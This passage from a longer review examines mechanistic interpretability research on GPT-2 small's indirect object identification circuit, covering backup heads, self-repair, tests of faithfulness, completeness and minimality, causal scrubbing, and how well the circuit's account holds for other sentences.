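The new method's top eight are not the same as the original eight, and they seem to do more of the repair. Holding them at their normal outputs after removing the Name Movers reduced the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the original eight. So the 2022 list is best read as a sample of the heads that compensate.

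The name "backup" is somewhat misleading. Rushing and Nanda found that on more varied text these heads sometimes move names even when no other heads are knocked out. They act as backups in IOI sentences, where the Name Movers in slightly earlier layers usually move the name first.

### Was dropout the cause?

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero at each step. Dropout would favor backups because the network has to predict well even when some of those values are missing. If dropout is the whole explanation, models trained without it should have no backup heads.

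Researchers discussing the paper online soon after it appeared tended to find dropout the intuitive explanation for backup heads. But GPT-Neo, a model of about the same size, seemed to have backup heads too, even though they believed it was trained without dropout. One of them gave GPT-Neo ten random tokens followed by the same ten. Four heads in layer 6 had the attention pattern of induction heads. Removing head 6.1 made the predictions worse, while removing the other three made them better. Once 6.1 was gone, however, removing the other three also made the predictions worse, so they had apparently been compensating for it. The experimenter tentatively concluded that compensation occurs without dropout, but to a lesser extent.

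McGrath and colleagues ran a much more thorough test on a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, which was definitely trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts and recorded how every later layer's direct effect on the top answer changed.

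In the examples they show, a later attention layer increased its contribution. They call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the most likely word, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

McGrath and colleagues write that this disproves the dropout hypothesis, but it shows only that dropout is not necessary. Dropout may still have contributed in GPT-2 small, where the repair was more complete, and there are some hints that it did. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small performs copy suppression, which means it lowers the scores of words that the model is about to repeat. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models, which had no dropout. But Pythia also uses separate matrices for reading and scoring words,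 which might matter just as much, and the Chinchilla experiment differed from the GPT-2 small work in its task, model size and use of whole layers. A clean test would train two copies of GPT-2 small that differ only in dropout, and none of these studies did that.

Backups are puzzling in models trained without dropout, because nobody disables the models' components in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks a component, which would favor robustness much as dropout does.

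Rushing and Nanda instead prefer the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the answer that each layer can improve. Many heads can move names. The first to detect a signal that a name needs moving moves it, and probably leaves a signal that the job is done. If an experimenter removes that head, the signal that the name needs moving is still there for the next head to act on. Self-repair would then be a by-product of how the model normally divides up its work.

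The paper has one fairly direct piece of evidence for the hypothesis: the backup heads started moving names when given the residual stream that the Name Movers read. But the hypothesis does not seem to cover everything, since previous-token and induction heads apparently have no such backups. The paper presents the hypothesis as speculative, which seems right.

### How much of the compensation is explained

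Copy suppression accounts for a good part of the repair in IOI. Without the Name Movers promoting "Mary", head 10.7 has less to suppress, so the logit difference recovers somewhat. To put a number on this, McDougall and colleagues recorded each later head's contribution to the logit difference before the knockout (x) and after it (y), and defined head c's share of the self-repair as

share of c = (y_c − x_c) / Σ_i (y_i − x_i)

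where the sum runs over the later heads. The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, have a combined share of 39%. The figure covers attention heads only, so it leaves out any compensation by MLPs or by the rescaling step.

This also partly explains why the effect of 10.7 changes sign. With nothing to suppress, its effect should shrink towards zero. For the effect to become positive, the head has to lower "John" more than "Mary", perhaps because "John" is then the stronger candidate when 10.7 reads the residual stream.

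McDougall and colleagues multiplied the Name Movers' output matrices with the later heads' query and key matrices and showed that the backup heads attend less to a name when a Name Mover is copying it. Removing the Name Movers makes the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it.

The backups' behavior depends on whether the Name Movers have copied the name, but the team could not identify which part of the Name Movers' output controls it. They tested the obvious candidate, the direction in the residual stream that raises Mary's logit, by removing it from the changes reaching the later heads' queries. Most of the backups responded much as before, so something else in the output must control them.

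*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compared two ways of disabling retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text. When the heads were removed entirely, the backups increased their contribution. When only the heads' direct output to selected later heads was removed, the backups' response was close to zero or slightly negative. So in that experiment, the signal that triggers a backup did not come directly from the missing heads, or at least not from them alone.

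Rushing and Nanda looked for mechanisms that apply beyond IOI. They ran GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and other models on ordinary text, up to a million tokens per model. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on unrelated text, and concentrated on the 2% of tokens where that head had the largest direct effect. Their measure is

self-repair = change in the correct word's logit − change in the head's direct effect

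If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers had some self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, and the model performed better without the head.

Part of this repair involves no other head or neuron. The final rescaling step divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's overall size. A head that helps predict the right word usually pushes in the same direction as other components, so removing it shrinks the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains is amplified:

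change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the word's logit is 15, S/S′ is 1.02 and the head had been adding 0.5. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% difference in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They had to cap extreme values to get a usable average, and they advise readers to treat the number as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a precise measurement.

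The rescaling should matter much less in IOI because it multiplies both names' logits by the same factor. A 2% change adds only about 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.56. Gong and colleagues confirmed that the rescaling does not make the backups respond. When they held the scale fixed, the documented backups kept about 80% of the growth in their effect and stood out from the other heads even more clearly.

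The remaining mechanism that Rushing and Nanda describe is erasure by individual MLP neurons. If a head adds x to a word's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons do much of the erasing at any one time. In Llama-7B, the most active one compensated for at least 10% of a particular head's effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons change with the text, and for one head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. Rushing and Nanda declined to give an overall share for erasure because it would depend too much on the details of the experiment.

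The 39% and the 30% cannot be added, because the 39% is a share of the compensation by attention heads in IOI, while the 30% is a fraction of a head's direct effect on ordinary text.

### Dormant heads or permanent counterweights

Most of this work describes the backups as inactive until something removes the Name Movers. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements true or false. In each one they found one or two neurons that carry slightly more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, they turned it down by degrees. At λ = 1 it is normal, at λ = 0 it does not distinguish true from false, and at λ = −1 it is what the opposite kind of statement would produce. They found that the contribution E of a later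 component is close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the signal, and γ is a fixed slope. If γ is negative, the component contributes more as the signal weakens; they call such a component a counterweight. A component that switched on only after a failure would produce a bend in the line. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the values at settings halfway between them, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range.

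They then tried the same thing on IOI in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the line, all with negative slopes. Other results also point to a gradual response. The backups' response grew as Gong and colleagues removed more of the Name Movers. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one after another, and the backup response rose while copy suppression fell almost to nothing.

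This is fairly convincing evidence against a switch, but a negative slope alone doesn't make a head a "counterweight". In the intact model λ is 1, so a component contributes own + γ, which can be zero or positive even when γ is negative. In the intact model that Gong and colleagues measured, the eight backups together added 0.57 to the logit difference. As a group they helped a little rather than opposing the Name Movers, so "counterweight" describes heads like 10.7 much better.

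A straight-line fit also does not identify the signal that the backups read, and three of the ten IOI heads did not fit one. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined, compared with the 30% on ordinary text, so the mix of mechanisms seems to depend heavily on the task and the method of measurement.

Knowing which heads respond most does not close the gap between the circuit and the full model either. Gong and colleagues removed the Name Movers from the full model and from an isolated circuit, then compared how far the logit difference fell in each. The two falls differed by 0.30 for the documented circuit, and by 0.24 when they replaced the documented backups with their own eight heads. Outside the documented IOI backups, their ranking correlated only weakly with the repair that each head actually carried out (0.12 on average, though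 positive in 11 of 12 cases).

### Does the task need spare heads?

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* describes tiny transformers that needed only two heads, which suggests that the task does not require backup heads. They were trained on only 60 sequences built from six names. One version had two layers with one head each. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's queries reduced accuracy by nearly 100%. Removing it from the values instead reduced accuracy by about 93%, and nothing compensated for either loss.

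But these experiments cannot establish that learning many other tasks gives pretrained models their spare heads, because a model with two heads has no room for spares. Testing this would require training a model with 144 heads only on IOI and seeing whether backups appeared.

Another comparison varies the training while keeping the model size and task fixed. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained two copies of GPT-2 small on another billion tokens of the same text in the same order. One copy had ordinary training, while the other also had to predict well when an algorithm made small changes to the word embeddings, chosen to harm its predictions as much as possible. Both copies still preferred the correct name in over 99% of IOI sentences.

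Elimadi then searched for the smallest set of connections, out of 32,491, that would reproduce a given share of the behaviour. Both copies needed about 1,000 connections to reproduce 85%. To reproduce 90%, the ordinary copy needed 4,000 while the other still needed 1,000, and to reproduce 95%, the ordinary copy needed 16,000 and the other 2,000. The counts are coarse because the search tried only certain sizes, but that isn't enough to explain the gap between the copies.

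So most of the connections in the ordinary copy's 95% circuit are there because of how that model learned, and the task doesn't require them. They are not necessarily backups, since Elimadi checked for backups only in much smaller circuits of 10 to 14 components. Still, it is surprising that the copy with the harsher training has the smaller circuit, because one would expect it to need the larger one if robustness came mainly from backups.

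## Testing whether the explanation is complete

Knocking out the three Name Mover Heads lowers GPT-2 small's logit difference by only 5%, because other heads compensate. A circuit can therefore match the model's score and still omit heads that the model would use in other conditions. To guard against this, Wang and colleagues set three tests. A circuit is faithful if it performs like the whole model, complete if it still does when the same heads are removed from both, and minimal if it contains no unnecessary heads. Their circuit did fairly well on faithfulness, passed a lenient version of the minimality test and failed the hardest version of the completeness test.

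All the tests use one quantity, F. F(C) is the average logit difference over the IOI sentences when the heads in circuit C run normally and every other head outputs its average over the three-name sentences. For the intact model, F(M) is 3.56. C \ K means the circuit without the heads in some set K, and M \ K means the whole model without them.

### Faithfulness

The faithfulness score is the gap between the model and the circuit, so lower is better:

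|F(M) − F(C)| = 0.46

The circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference, about 3.10 out of 3.56. A logit difference of 3.10 makes "Mary" about 22 times as probable as "John", compared with 35 times in the full model.

To see how demanding the test was, the team also scored a naive circuit with 13 heads, half of the full list: the three Name Movers, the four S-Inhibition Heads, the two Previous Token Heads, two Induction Heads and two Duplicate Token Heads. This circuit left a gap of only 0.1, keeping about 97% of the logit difference, and was more faithful than the circuit the team was proposing.

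The naive circuit lacks 13 heads that affect the score, but it probably still scores close to 3.56 because its omissions cancel out. It has no Negative Name Mover Heads, which normally lower the logit difference. Removing those two heads from the full circuit raised its score to 4.07. The naive circuit also has no backup heads or "fuzzy" heads, most of which raise the logit difference slightly, so leaving them out brings the score back down.

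A good faithfulness score is weak evidence that a circuit has the right parts. If the team had looked only for the smallest circuit with the best score, it might have stopped at 13 heads and never reported the negative or backup heads.

### Completeness

A circuit is complete if the following gap is small for every set K of heads in the circuit:

incompleteness(K) = |F(M \ K) − F(C \ K)|

When K is empty, this is the faithfulness score. Other choices of K test whether removing K affects the circuit and the model in the same way.

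Wang and colleagues explain the idea with a model that has two identical, separate paths, C₁ and C₂, joined by an OR, so that either path is enough to do the task. If the model scores 3 with one path or both, a circuit containing only C₁ also scores 3 and is perfectly faithful. But if K is the whole of C₁, removing K leaves the circuit with nothing and a score of 0, while the model still has C₂ and scores 3. The gap of 3 shows that the circuit is missing a path.

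Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) generalise this example in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They sort the connections in a circuit into AND gates, where a component needs all of its inputs, OR gates, where any one input is enough, and ADDER gates, where the inputs add up. The smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness includes only one input to each OR gate, so a search for small, faithful circuits will tend to leave out the others. Most search methods also start from the normal model and break connections, and breaking one input to an OR gate changes nothing. Starting from a corrupted run and restoring connections finds the OR gates but misses parts of the AND gates, so Chen and colleagues combine the two approaches. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function.

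A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, far too many to check. The Redwood team therefore chose K at random, by taking a whole class of heads (such as all the Name Movers), or by a greedy search for sets that produce a large gap. With random sets and whole classes, every gap was small, so the circuit looked complete, but the greedy search found sets with gaps of up to 3.09.

For the worst set the team found, the circuit and the model differ by 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. By coincidence, the faithfulness figure is also 87%, the share of the original logit difference that the intact circuit preserves. The gap is therefore nearly as large as the intact circuit's own logit difference.

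The greedy search started with an empty K and added one head at a time, each time picking the best of ten randomly chosen candidates. The team ran it ten times and kept the five sets with the largest gaps. According to the main text, the search maximised the incompleteness score. The printed algorithm instead picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own score, and uses incompleteness only to choose which sets to keep. If the team ran the printed version, a search that maximised incompleteness directly might well find a set that scores above 3.09.

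The team found these sets hard to interpret because they mix heads from several classes. One consists of a Negative Name Mover (10.7), an Induction Head (5.5) and both Previous Token Heads (2.2 and 4.11). The paper lists four sets, and each contains at least one Induction Head and at least one Previous Token Head. This might mean that parts of the model outside the circuit can also detect a repeated name, but four sets are weak evidence.

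The naive circuit did worse than the full circuit on the easier versions of the test. With random sets and whole classes, the damaged model scored much higher than the damaged naive circuit, so the naive circuit was obviously incomplete. Under the greedy search, however, the gaps for the two circuits were similarly large. The 13 extra heads improved the explanation in ordinary cases but apparently did little for the worst case.

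How much this failure matters depends on what the explanation is for. Normal use of GPT-2 small doesn't involve removing unusual combinations of heads, so the circuit could still be a good account of what the intact model mostly does. But it is a much worse basis for predicting how the model will behave after someone edits it.

Later researchers have mostly used versions of the test that need less computation. Gong and colleagues, for example, fixed K as the three Name Movers and compared how far the logit difference fell in the model and in the circuit. The two falls differed by 0.30 for the documented circuit, 0.47 for the circuit without its backups, and 0.50 when eight random heads replaced the backups.

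The lowest difference, 0.18, came from adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the Name Movers were knocked out. But knocking out those eight along with the Name Movers did not closely reproduce the effect of knocking out the documented backups, and it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text much more. A circuit with the wrong heads can therefore have low incompleteness on a single K, just as it can have high faithfulness.

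Chen and colleagues avoid choosing K. They argue that sampling too few subsets makes the original score unreliable, and they follow earlier work by removing the entire circuit from the model and checking whether performance collapses. This takes one experiment instead of 67 million, but it is a different test. A circuit can pass with only one input from each AND gate, because removing that input breaks the gate. Such a circuit could not do the task by itself.

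### Minimality

Adding heads to a circuit is an easy way to make it more complete, and the whole model is trivially complete. The minimality test is there to stop this. For each head v in the circuit, the researcher has to find some set K of other heads for which the following score is high:

minimality(v) = |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

(The main text of *Interpretability in the Wild* misprints this formula, but the caption to its chart of the scores has it right.)

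K is necessary because if another head can substitute for the one being tested, testing that head alone would make it appear to contribute nothing. Removing the substitute first reveals the head's contribution.

"Interpretability in the Wild" tests S-Inhibition Head 8.10 by letting K, the set of heads removed from the circuit, be the other three S-Inhibition Heads. With all four missing, the circuit's logit difference was 0.24. Restoring 8.10 raised it to 1.01, so the head's minimality score is 0.77, or 22% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. The table gives this result with several others.

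| Head v | Class | Other heads removed (K) | F without v | F with v | Score, as % of 3.56 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | Duplicate Token | 0.10, 3.0 | 0.60 | 1.90 | 37% |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | 11.10 | 4.07 | 3.13 | 26% |
| 8.10 | S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.24 | 1.01 | 22% |
| 9.9 | Name Mover | None | 2.26 | 2.62 | 10% |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 9.9, 10.0 | 2.11 | 1.91 | 6% |
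| 9.0 | Backup Name Mover | All name movers and negative heads | 0.41 | 0.45 | 1% |

All 26 heads scored at least 1%, and Wang and colleagues took this to mean that they had not included irrelevant heads. The standard is lenient because minimality needs only one favourable K for each head, which the researchers were free to look for, whereas a single bad K refutes completeness. For most heads they used the rest of the head's own class. For others, such as the fuzzy Induction Heads 5.8 and 5.9, they had to remove the two Negative Name Movers instead. The weakest heads, 9.0 and 11.9, changed the logit difference by only 0.04.

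The absolute value in the formula also hides the direction of the effect. Head 9.6 is one of the three Name Movers, but restoring it while the other two were missing lowered the circuit's score from 2.11 to 1.91. It still passes the test because the formula treats a decrease the same as an increase. Presumably the circuit's backup and negative heads were responding to it.

No other head is missing in the row for 9.9, so 2.62 should be the score of the intact circuit, but the faithfulness experiment gave 3.10. The two experiments presumably differed in some detail. If 2.62 were right, the circuit would keep 74% of the model's logit difference instead of 87%.

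Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the 1% standard with a statistical one. They added random paths to the circuit, on the assumption that these were useless, and measured how much the score changed when they removed a connection from one of those paths. A connection in the real circuit should matter more than most of these. Some connections in the IOI circuit did not, and the team could remove about 20% of them with little loss of faithfulness. (They tested connections while Wang and colleagues tested heads, so both results could be correct.)

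The IOI circuit also failed the other two strict tests. One required the circuit and the model to beat each other about equally often on individual sentences. The other required the performance of what remained after removing the circuit to be statistically independent of the full model's performance. These tests are very hard to pass. For example, a circuit that scored 1% below the model on every sentence would completely fail the first test. On an easier test, the IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits, even ones with 90% of the model's connections. The circuit is clearly far from an arbitrary piece of the network, but it is not the exact mechanism.

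### What stands in for a missing head

Every score so far depends on what the researchers put in place of the heads they switched off. The Redwood team at first replaced each head's output with its average over the IOI sentences, and by that test a circuit without the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads could have passed as faithful. The team could recognise this mistake only because it already suspected that the task involved detecting repetition.

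*Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* (2024) directly compares several kinds of replacement on IOI by measuring how much the model's loss rises when each replaces a single head or MLP. The "optimal" replacement is the constant that raises the loss least. For the median component, this constant raised the loss 33% as much as an ordinary average did, 18% as much as a value from another sentence, and 11% as much as zero. Much of a component's apparent importance may therefore come from the disruption caused by a strange replacement rather than from the loss of the component's information.

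The problem gets worse when researchers replace most of a model at once. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which still uses the three criteria from the IOI paper, tested circuits by replacing about a thousand heads. When the replacement values were too far from the heads' usual outputs, the later layers received input unlike any they had received before, and the test could not distinguish better sets of heads from worse ones. The test could distinguish them when the replacement values were averages over matched sentences, as in the IOI work.

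The most thorough check of the 87% came from Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They kept the IOI circuit fixed and varied the details of the test:

- Cutting individual connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores.
- Replacing a head's output with its output on one other sentence, instead of an average, gave lower scores.
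- Replacing outputs at every token position, instead of sparing the circuit's heads only at their own positions, also changed the result, and consistently lowered it.
- Averaging over more three-name sentences raised the score.
- Sentences where the subject's name comes first in the opening clause scored higher than those where it comes second.

The most troubling result comes from testing the connections. The circuit is a diagram of heads with arrows between them, but the original test switched only heads on and off. Each remaining head could therefore read the output of every other remaining head, even where the diagram had no arrow between them. Cutting the connections that are not in the diagram is a closer test of what Wang and colleagues proposed. In that test the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit preferred "Mary" more strongly than the full model did. The cut connections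 evidently include some that normally weaken this preference.

The order of the arithmetic also affects the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences, then calculated the circuit's average as a percentage of the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. The ratio of the averages is 4.0/4.1, or 98%, even though the circuit recovers 75% on one sentence and 1,000% on the other. Averaging those two percentages gives 538%. On the real data, Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores, with a few sentences in the tens of thousands of percent.

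These extremes come partly from dividing by small numbers. But the scores also varied widely among ordinary sentences, with the middle half covering a range of up to 50 percentage points. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. A conference reviewer of the IOI paper had already objected to comparing averages, because a circuit can get a perfect score by being higher than the model on half of the sentences and lower on the rest.

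Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of replacement partly defines the task, and they do not conclude that one method is right. Setting heads to zero removes even the information that a name should come next, so a circuit can pass only if it includes the components that determine this. Using averages over similar sentences keeps that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. They show the same effect in a tiny model compiled from known code, so its true circuit was known. One connection in that model carried only the positions of the words. It belonged to the circuit when the replacement was zero but not when the replacement came from another input, because the positions were the same in both inputs.

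This seems right, and it means the 87% is a score for choosing between two names. It is a much less informative measure of how much of the model's behaviour the team had explained.

### Causal scrubbing

By the time the paper came out, the Redwood team considered causal scrubbing, another of its methods, a more robust way to check a circuit. The researcher writes down which paths through the model matter. The algorithm then replaces the signal on every other path with the signal from a different sentence and measures how much of the behaviour remains. It treats each path from input to output separately, so one head can send its correct output along one path and a replacement along another.

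Alexandre Variengien, the IOI paper's second author, applied this to the circuit as part of his work at Redwood and posted the results in a forum discussion of the paper. The replacements came from sentences with the same template and other names. He ran two experiments on 100 samples:

| What the hypothesis allowed | Logit difference (mean ± standard deviation) | Share of the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
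| The circuit's heads, with MLPs on any path between them | 1.854 ± 2.127 | 50% ± 57 |
| Only direct connections between the circuit's heads, with freer paths into some of their inputs | 0.831 ± 2.127 | 22% ± 64 |

The 50% is the fairer test of the published explanation, which never claimed to cover the MLPs. The drop to 22% suggests that MLPs between the heads do a good deal of the work, although the experiments differ in other ways too. (The identical spread of 2.127 in both rows does not fit with the different percentages, so one of these numbers is probably a slip.)

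The ± figures describe how much individual samples vary. The uncertainty in the averages is much smaller, about 0.2 for 100 samples, so the fall from 87% to 50% is not just noise. But the variation between samples means that, if the values roughly follow a bell curve, the scrubbed model prefers "John" in about a fifth of the sentences in the first experiment and a third in the second, compared with under 1% for the intact model. Variengien did not know what caused the variation, but he suspected that different names trigger different structures inside GPT-2 small.

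He gave two reasons for the gap between 50% and 87%. First, a signal from another sentence is more destructive than an average because it can point to a specific wrong name. Second, causal scrubbing checks paths instead of heads. In the faithfulness test, the Name Movers could read the Induction Heads' correct output at the second "John", a connection that is not in the circuit diagram and that causal scrubbing blocks.

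The test may have been too easy because the replacement sentences also repeated a name. The scrubbed paths could still have carried the information that a name was repeated, much as the team's early averages did.

Variengien concluded that the explanation was "not as good as I thought" but that the results were not low enough to strongly question the paper's claims. His best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing how the model does IOI, but that many other paths also matter and can't be described briefly. This is a reasonable interpretation of the 50% figure, and it is considerably more modest than "87% of the performance" sounds.

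A high score would not have proved the explanation complete either. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested the method on artificial networks with known answers. The method confirmed true hypotheses but also passed some false ones, because the replacements made the network do better on some inputs and worse on others, and the errors cancelled on average. Miller and colleagues add that the full test is often infeasible because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

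### How much faithfulness is enough

Wang and colleagues did not set a pass mark for faithfulness, and the choice of mark greatly affects the circuit's size. In Elimadi's ordinarily trained copy of GPT-2 small, the 1,000 highest-ranked connections reproduced 87% of the behaviour, on a scale where 0% means that every connection carries signals from a sentence with the names swapped. Reaching 91% took 8,000 connections, and reaching 98% took 16,000.

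Reaching 95% therefore takes between 8,000 and 16,000 connections. In another ordinary copy, trained on different web text, it took between 4,000 and 8,000. The search ranked connections by an approximate score, so a better method might need fewer. With this search, reaching 85% takes about 3% of the model's 32,491 connections, while reaching 95% takes between an eighth and a half of them.

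## Whether the explanation holds for other sentences

The completeness tests took all their sentences from the 15 templates on which the Redwood team had found the circuit. But Wang and colleagues also summarised the circuit as a three-step algorithm, which makes predictions about other sentences too:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
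3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

### Repeating the correct name

If GPT-2 small works like this, a second "Mary" should make it fail, because step 2 would remove both names and leave neither to output. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a short sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the opening and the clause where John gives something. As a control, they inserted a similar sentence about John, so that "John" appeared three times and "Mary" once.

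| Inserted sentence | Mean logit difference | Mean probability of the correct name | Wrong name preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| About the subject (John) | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| About the indirect object (Mary) | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

Adding a sentence that repeated "Mary" made the model prefer the wrong name about 33 times as often as usual. The control, a sentence that repeated "John" instead, made the task slightly easier, so the model isn't distracted by just any extra sentence.

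The prediction was right about the direction of the effect but less accurate about its size. With both names removed, the algorithm could only pick at random, which would give the right name half the time, but GPT-2 small still gave the right name the higher probability in 76.6% of these sentences. The team noticed that the S-Inhibition Heads, which normally attend to the second "John", now attended to the second "Mary" as well. Ordinary sentences contain only one "Mary", and the team did not work out how the model chooses between the names when these heads attend to both.

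Wang and colleagues presented the test as a check on whether their explanation was useful. They conceded that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit, given enough effort. One of the team had needed about an hour to think of them. The concession seems right, since repeating the answer is a natural idea for anyone trying to confuse a language model. The result is good evidence that GPT-2 small relies on repetition, but weak evidence that knowing the 26 heads helps to predict the model's failures.

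### A rule for the templates or for English

Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, published a counterexample in February 2023. In it, Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to someone. The model has to name the recipient.

The names, in order, are Alice, Bob, Charlie, Charlie and Bob. Bob and Charlie both occur twice, so step 2 removes them, and step 3 outputs "Alice". But the right answer is "Charlie", and Casper found that GPT-2 small outputs it.

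The shorter form of the rule, to answer with the name that isn't the subject of the main clause, doesn't help here because two of the three names, Alice and Charlie, fit it.

Casper concluded that the team had explained a simpler task than indirect object identification in general, and had left the model's ability on other sentences unexplained. One sentence is enough to show this, because the algorithm and the model give different answers to it. The example's implications for the circuit are much less clear, because Casper looked only at the model's answer, not at its attention heads. The S-Inhibition Heads might still be steering the model away from Bob, as they do in the templates, while something else makes it choose the person with the birthday over the person who mentioned it.

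A reviewer of the conference submission had already objected that the paper defined indirect object identification incorrectly. In grammar, the indirect object is the recipient, regardless of whether a name repeats. In the 15 templates, the recipient is always the name that appears only once, but only because the team wrote them that way. A researcher who had helped the team answer the reviewers later wrote that the objection was correct.

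The conference's programme chairs asked for a "stronger and more critical" discussion of limitations, and told the team to justify its claims or tone them down. Some of the early wording was generous. In the conference's listing, the abstract by Wang and colleagues says the task "requires logical reasoning", a phrase missing from the preprint's abstract. The preprint also calls the work narrow, and compares it to studying a model organism in biology, where researchers learn about many species by examining one closely.

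In comments accompanying the paper, the team acknowledged that GPT-2 small probably uses a subtly different circuit for each template, and that the 26 heads were likely just the circuit most active across all of them. As evidence, it cited the logit difference, which varied between sentences with a standard deviation of about 40%. The team had no good explanation for this variation.

A reader asked whether this meant that the circuit was incomplete. The team agreed that in this sense it was, because every experiment had averaged over the full set of sentences and none had examined how individual sentences differ. They expected the circuit for each sentence to be a variation on the published one. They guessed that the circuits vary because other components feed the meaning of the object into them. For example, "a dog" is a plausible recipient of a bone, while a kiss makes a person's name more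 likely.

### When the algorithm should fail and the model succeeds

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reused the team's adversarial idea with two families of sentences, in which the correct name occurs two or three times. The three-step algorithm should fail on all of them. GPT-2 small chose the correct name about 89% of the time when it occurred twice. That is well above the 76.6% from the original experiment, so the exact wording of the extra material evidently affects accuracy.

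More surprisingly, the 26-head circuit did better on these sentences than the full model when run on its own. The researchers call the reason "S2 hacking", after the label for the second "John", and trace it to the knockout procedure. The circuit includes the heads that detect repetition, but only at the second "John". At the second "Mary", the knockout replaces their outputs with averages, so the isolated circuit has little information that "Mary" has repeated and avoids "John" as usual. The full model detects both repetitions, and the two signals conflict.

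The circuit therefore succeeds on the new sentences partly because it misses information that the full model doesn't miss, so its success cannot explain how the full model reaches 89%.

The study also looked for the circuits that GPT-2 small uses on the new sentences. These circuits contained all the original heads and shared 85% to 92% of the connections, depending on the family. So the heads seem to carry over much better than the algorithm does.

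Step 2 of the algorithm deletes a name entirely, whereas the S-Inhibition Heads only shift the Name Movers' attention from one name towards another, by an amount that can vary. If both names repeat, the model can therefore still favour the right one, as long as the push away from "John" is stronger than the push away from "Mary". The algorithm is a convenient summary of the heads for sentences with one repeated name, but not for Casper's example or the sentences that repeat both names.

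### The order of the names

The original study mostly averaged over the two name orders, "Mary and John" and "John and Mary". *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two orders, using one sentence for each.

They broke GPT-2 small's internal activity into features with sparse autoencoders, the same kind of network that Kissane and colleagues used. They also replaced each MLP with a related network, so that every remaining step from one feature to another was linear once the attention weights were fixed. They could then trace the final prediction back through the features in a single pass and discard those that contributed little. This didn't require knocking out any part of the model, so it avoided triggering the backup heads.

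Ge and colleagues mostly agreed with the 2022 account about which heads are involved, as seven of the ten they list are in the original circuit. But they report that the model used "completely different" features inside those heads for the two sentences.

When the sentence begins "John and Mary", they describe the process roughly as follows:

- "Mary" comes straight after "and", and a feature marks it as the second of two linked names.
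- At the second "John", an induction feature raises the score of "and", because "and" followed "John" the first time.
- At the final "to", a feature that looks for possible recipients picks up this information and, in effect, asks for the name after "and".
- The Name Mover Heads find "Mary" and copy it.

Retrieving the name after "and" gives the wrong answer when the sentence begins "Mary and John". In that case, a different feature marks "Mary" as the likely main topic of the text. The repeated "John" suppresses retrieval of the name after "and", and the model retrieves the main topic instead.

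Ge and colleagues call this interpretation non-rigorous and warn that it might not generalise, which is fair for an analysis of two sentences. But Kissane and colleagues separately found that the position signal depends on whether the first "John" comes before or after "and", which fits well with the importance of that word here.

Whether the two name orders use two circuits depends partly on how one defines a circuit. The position signal has two values, and a sparse autoencoder's features can only be zero or positive, so the autoencoder would likely use a different feature for each value. If that were the only difference, it would be more natural to say that both orders use one circuit, with different values of the position signal. But the "main topic" feature suggests that the model also has two ways of representing the right answer.

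### Transfer between sentence forms

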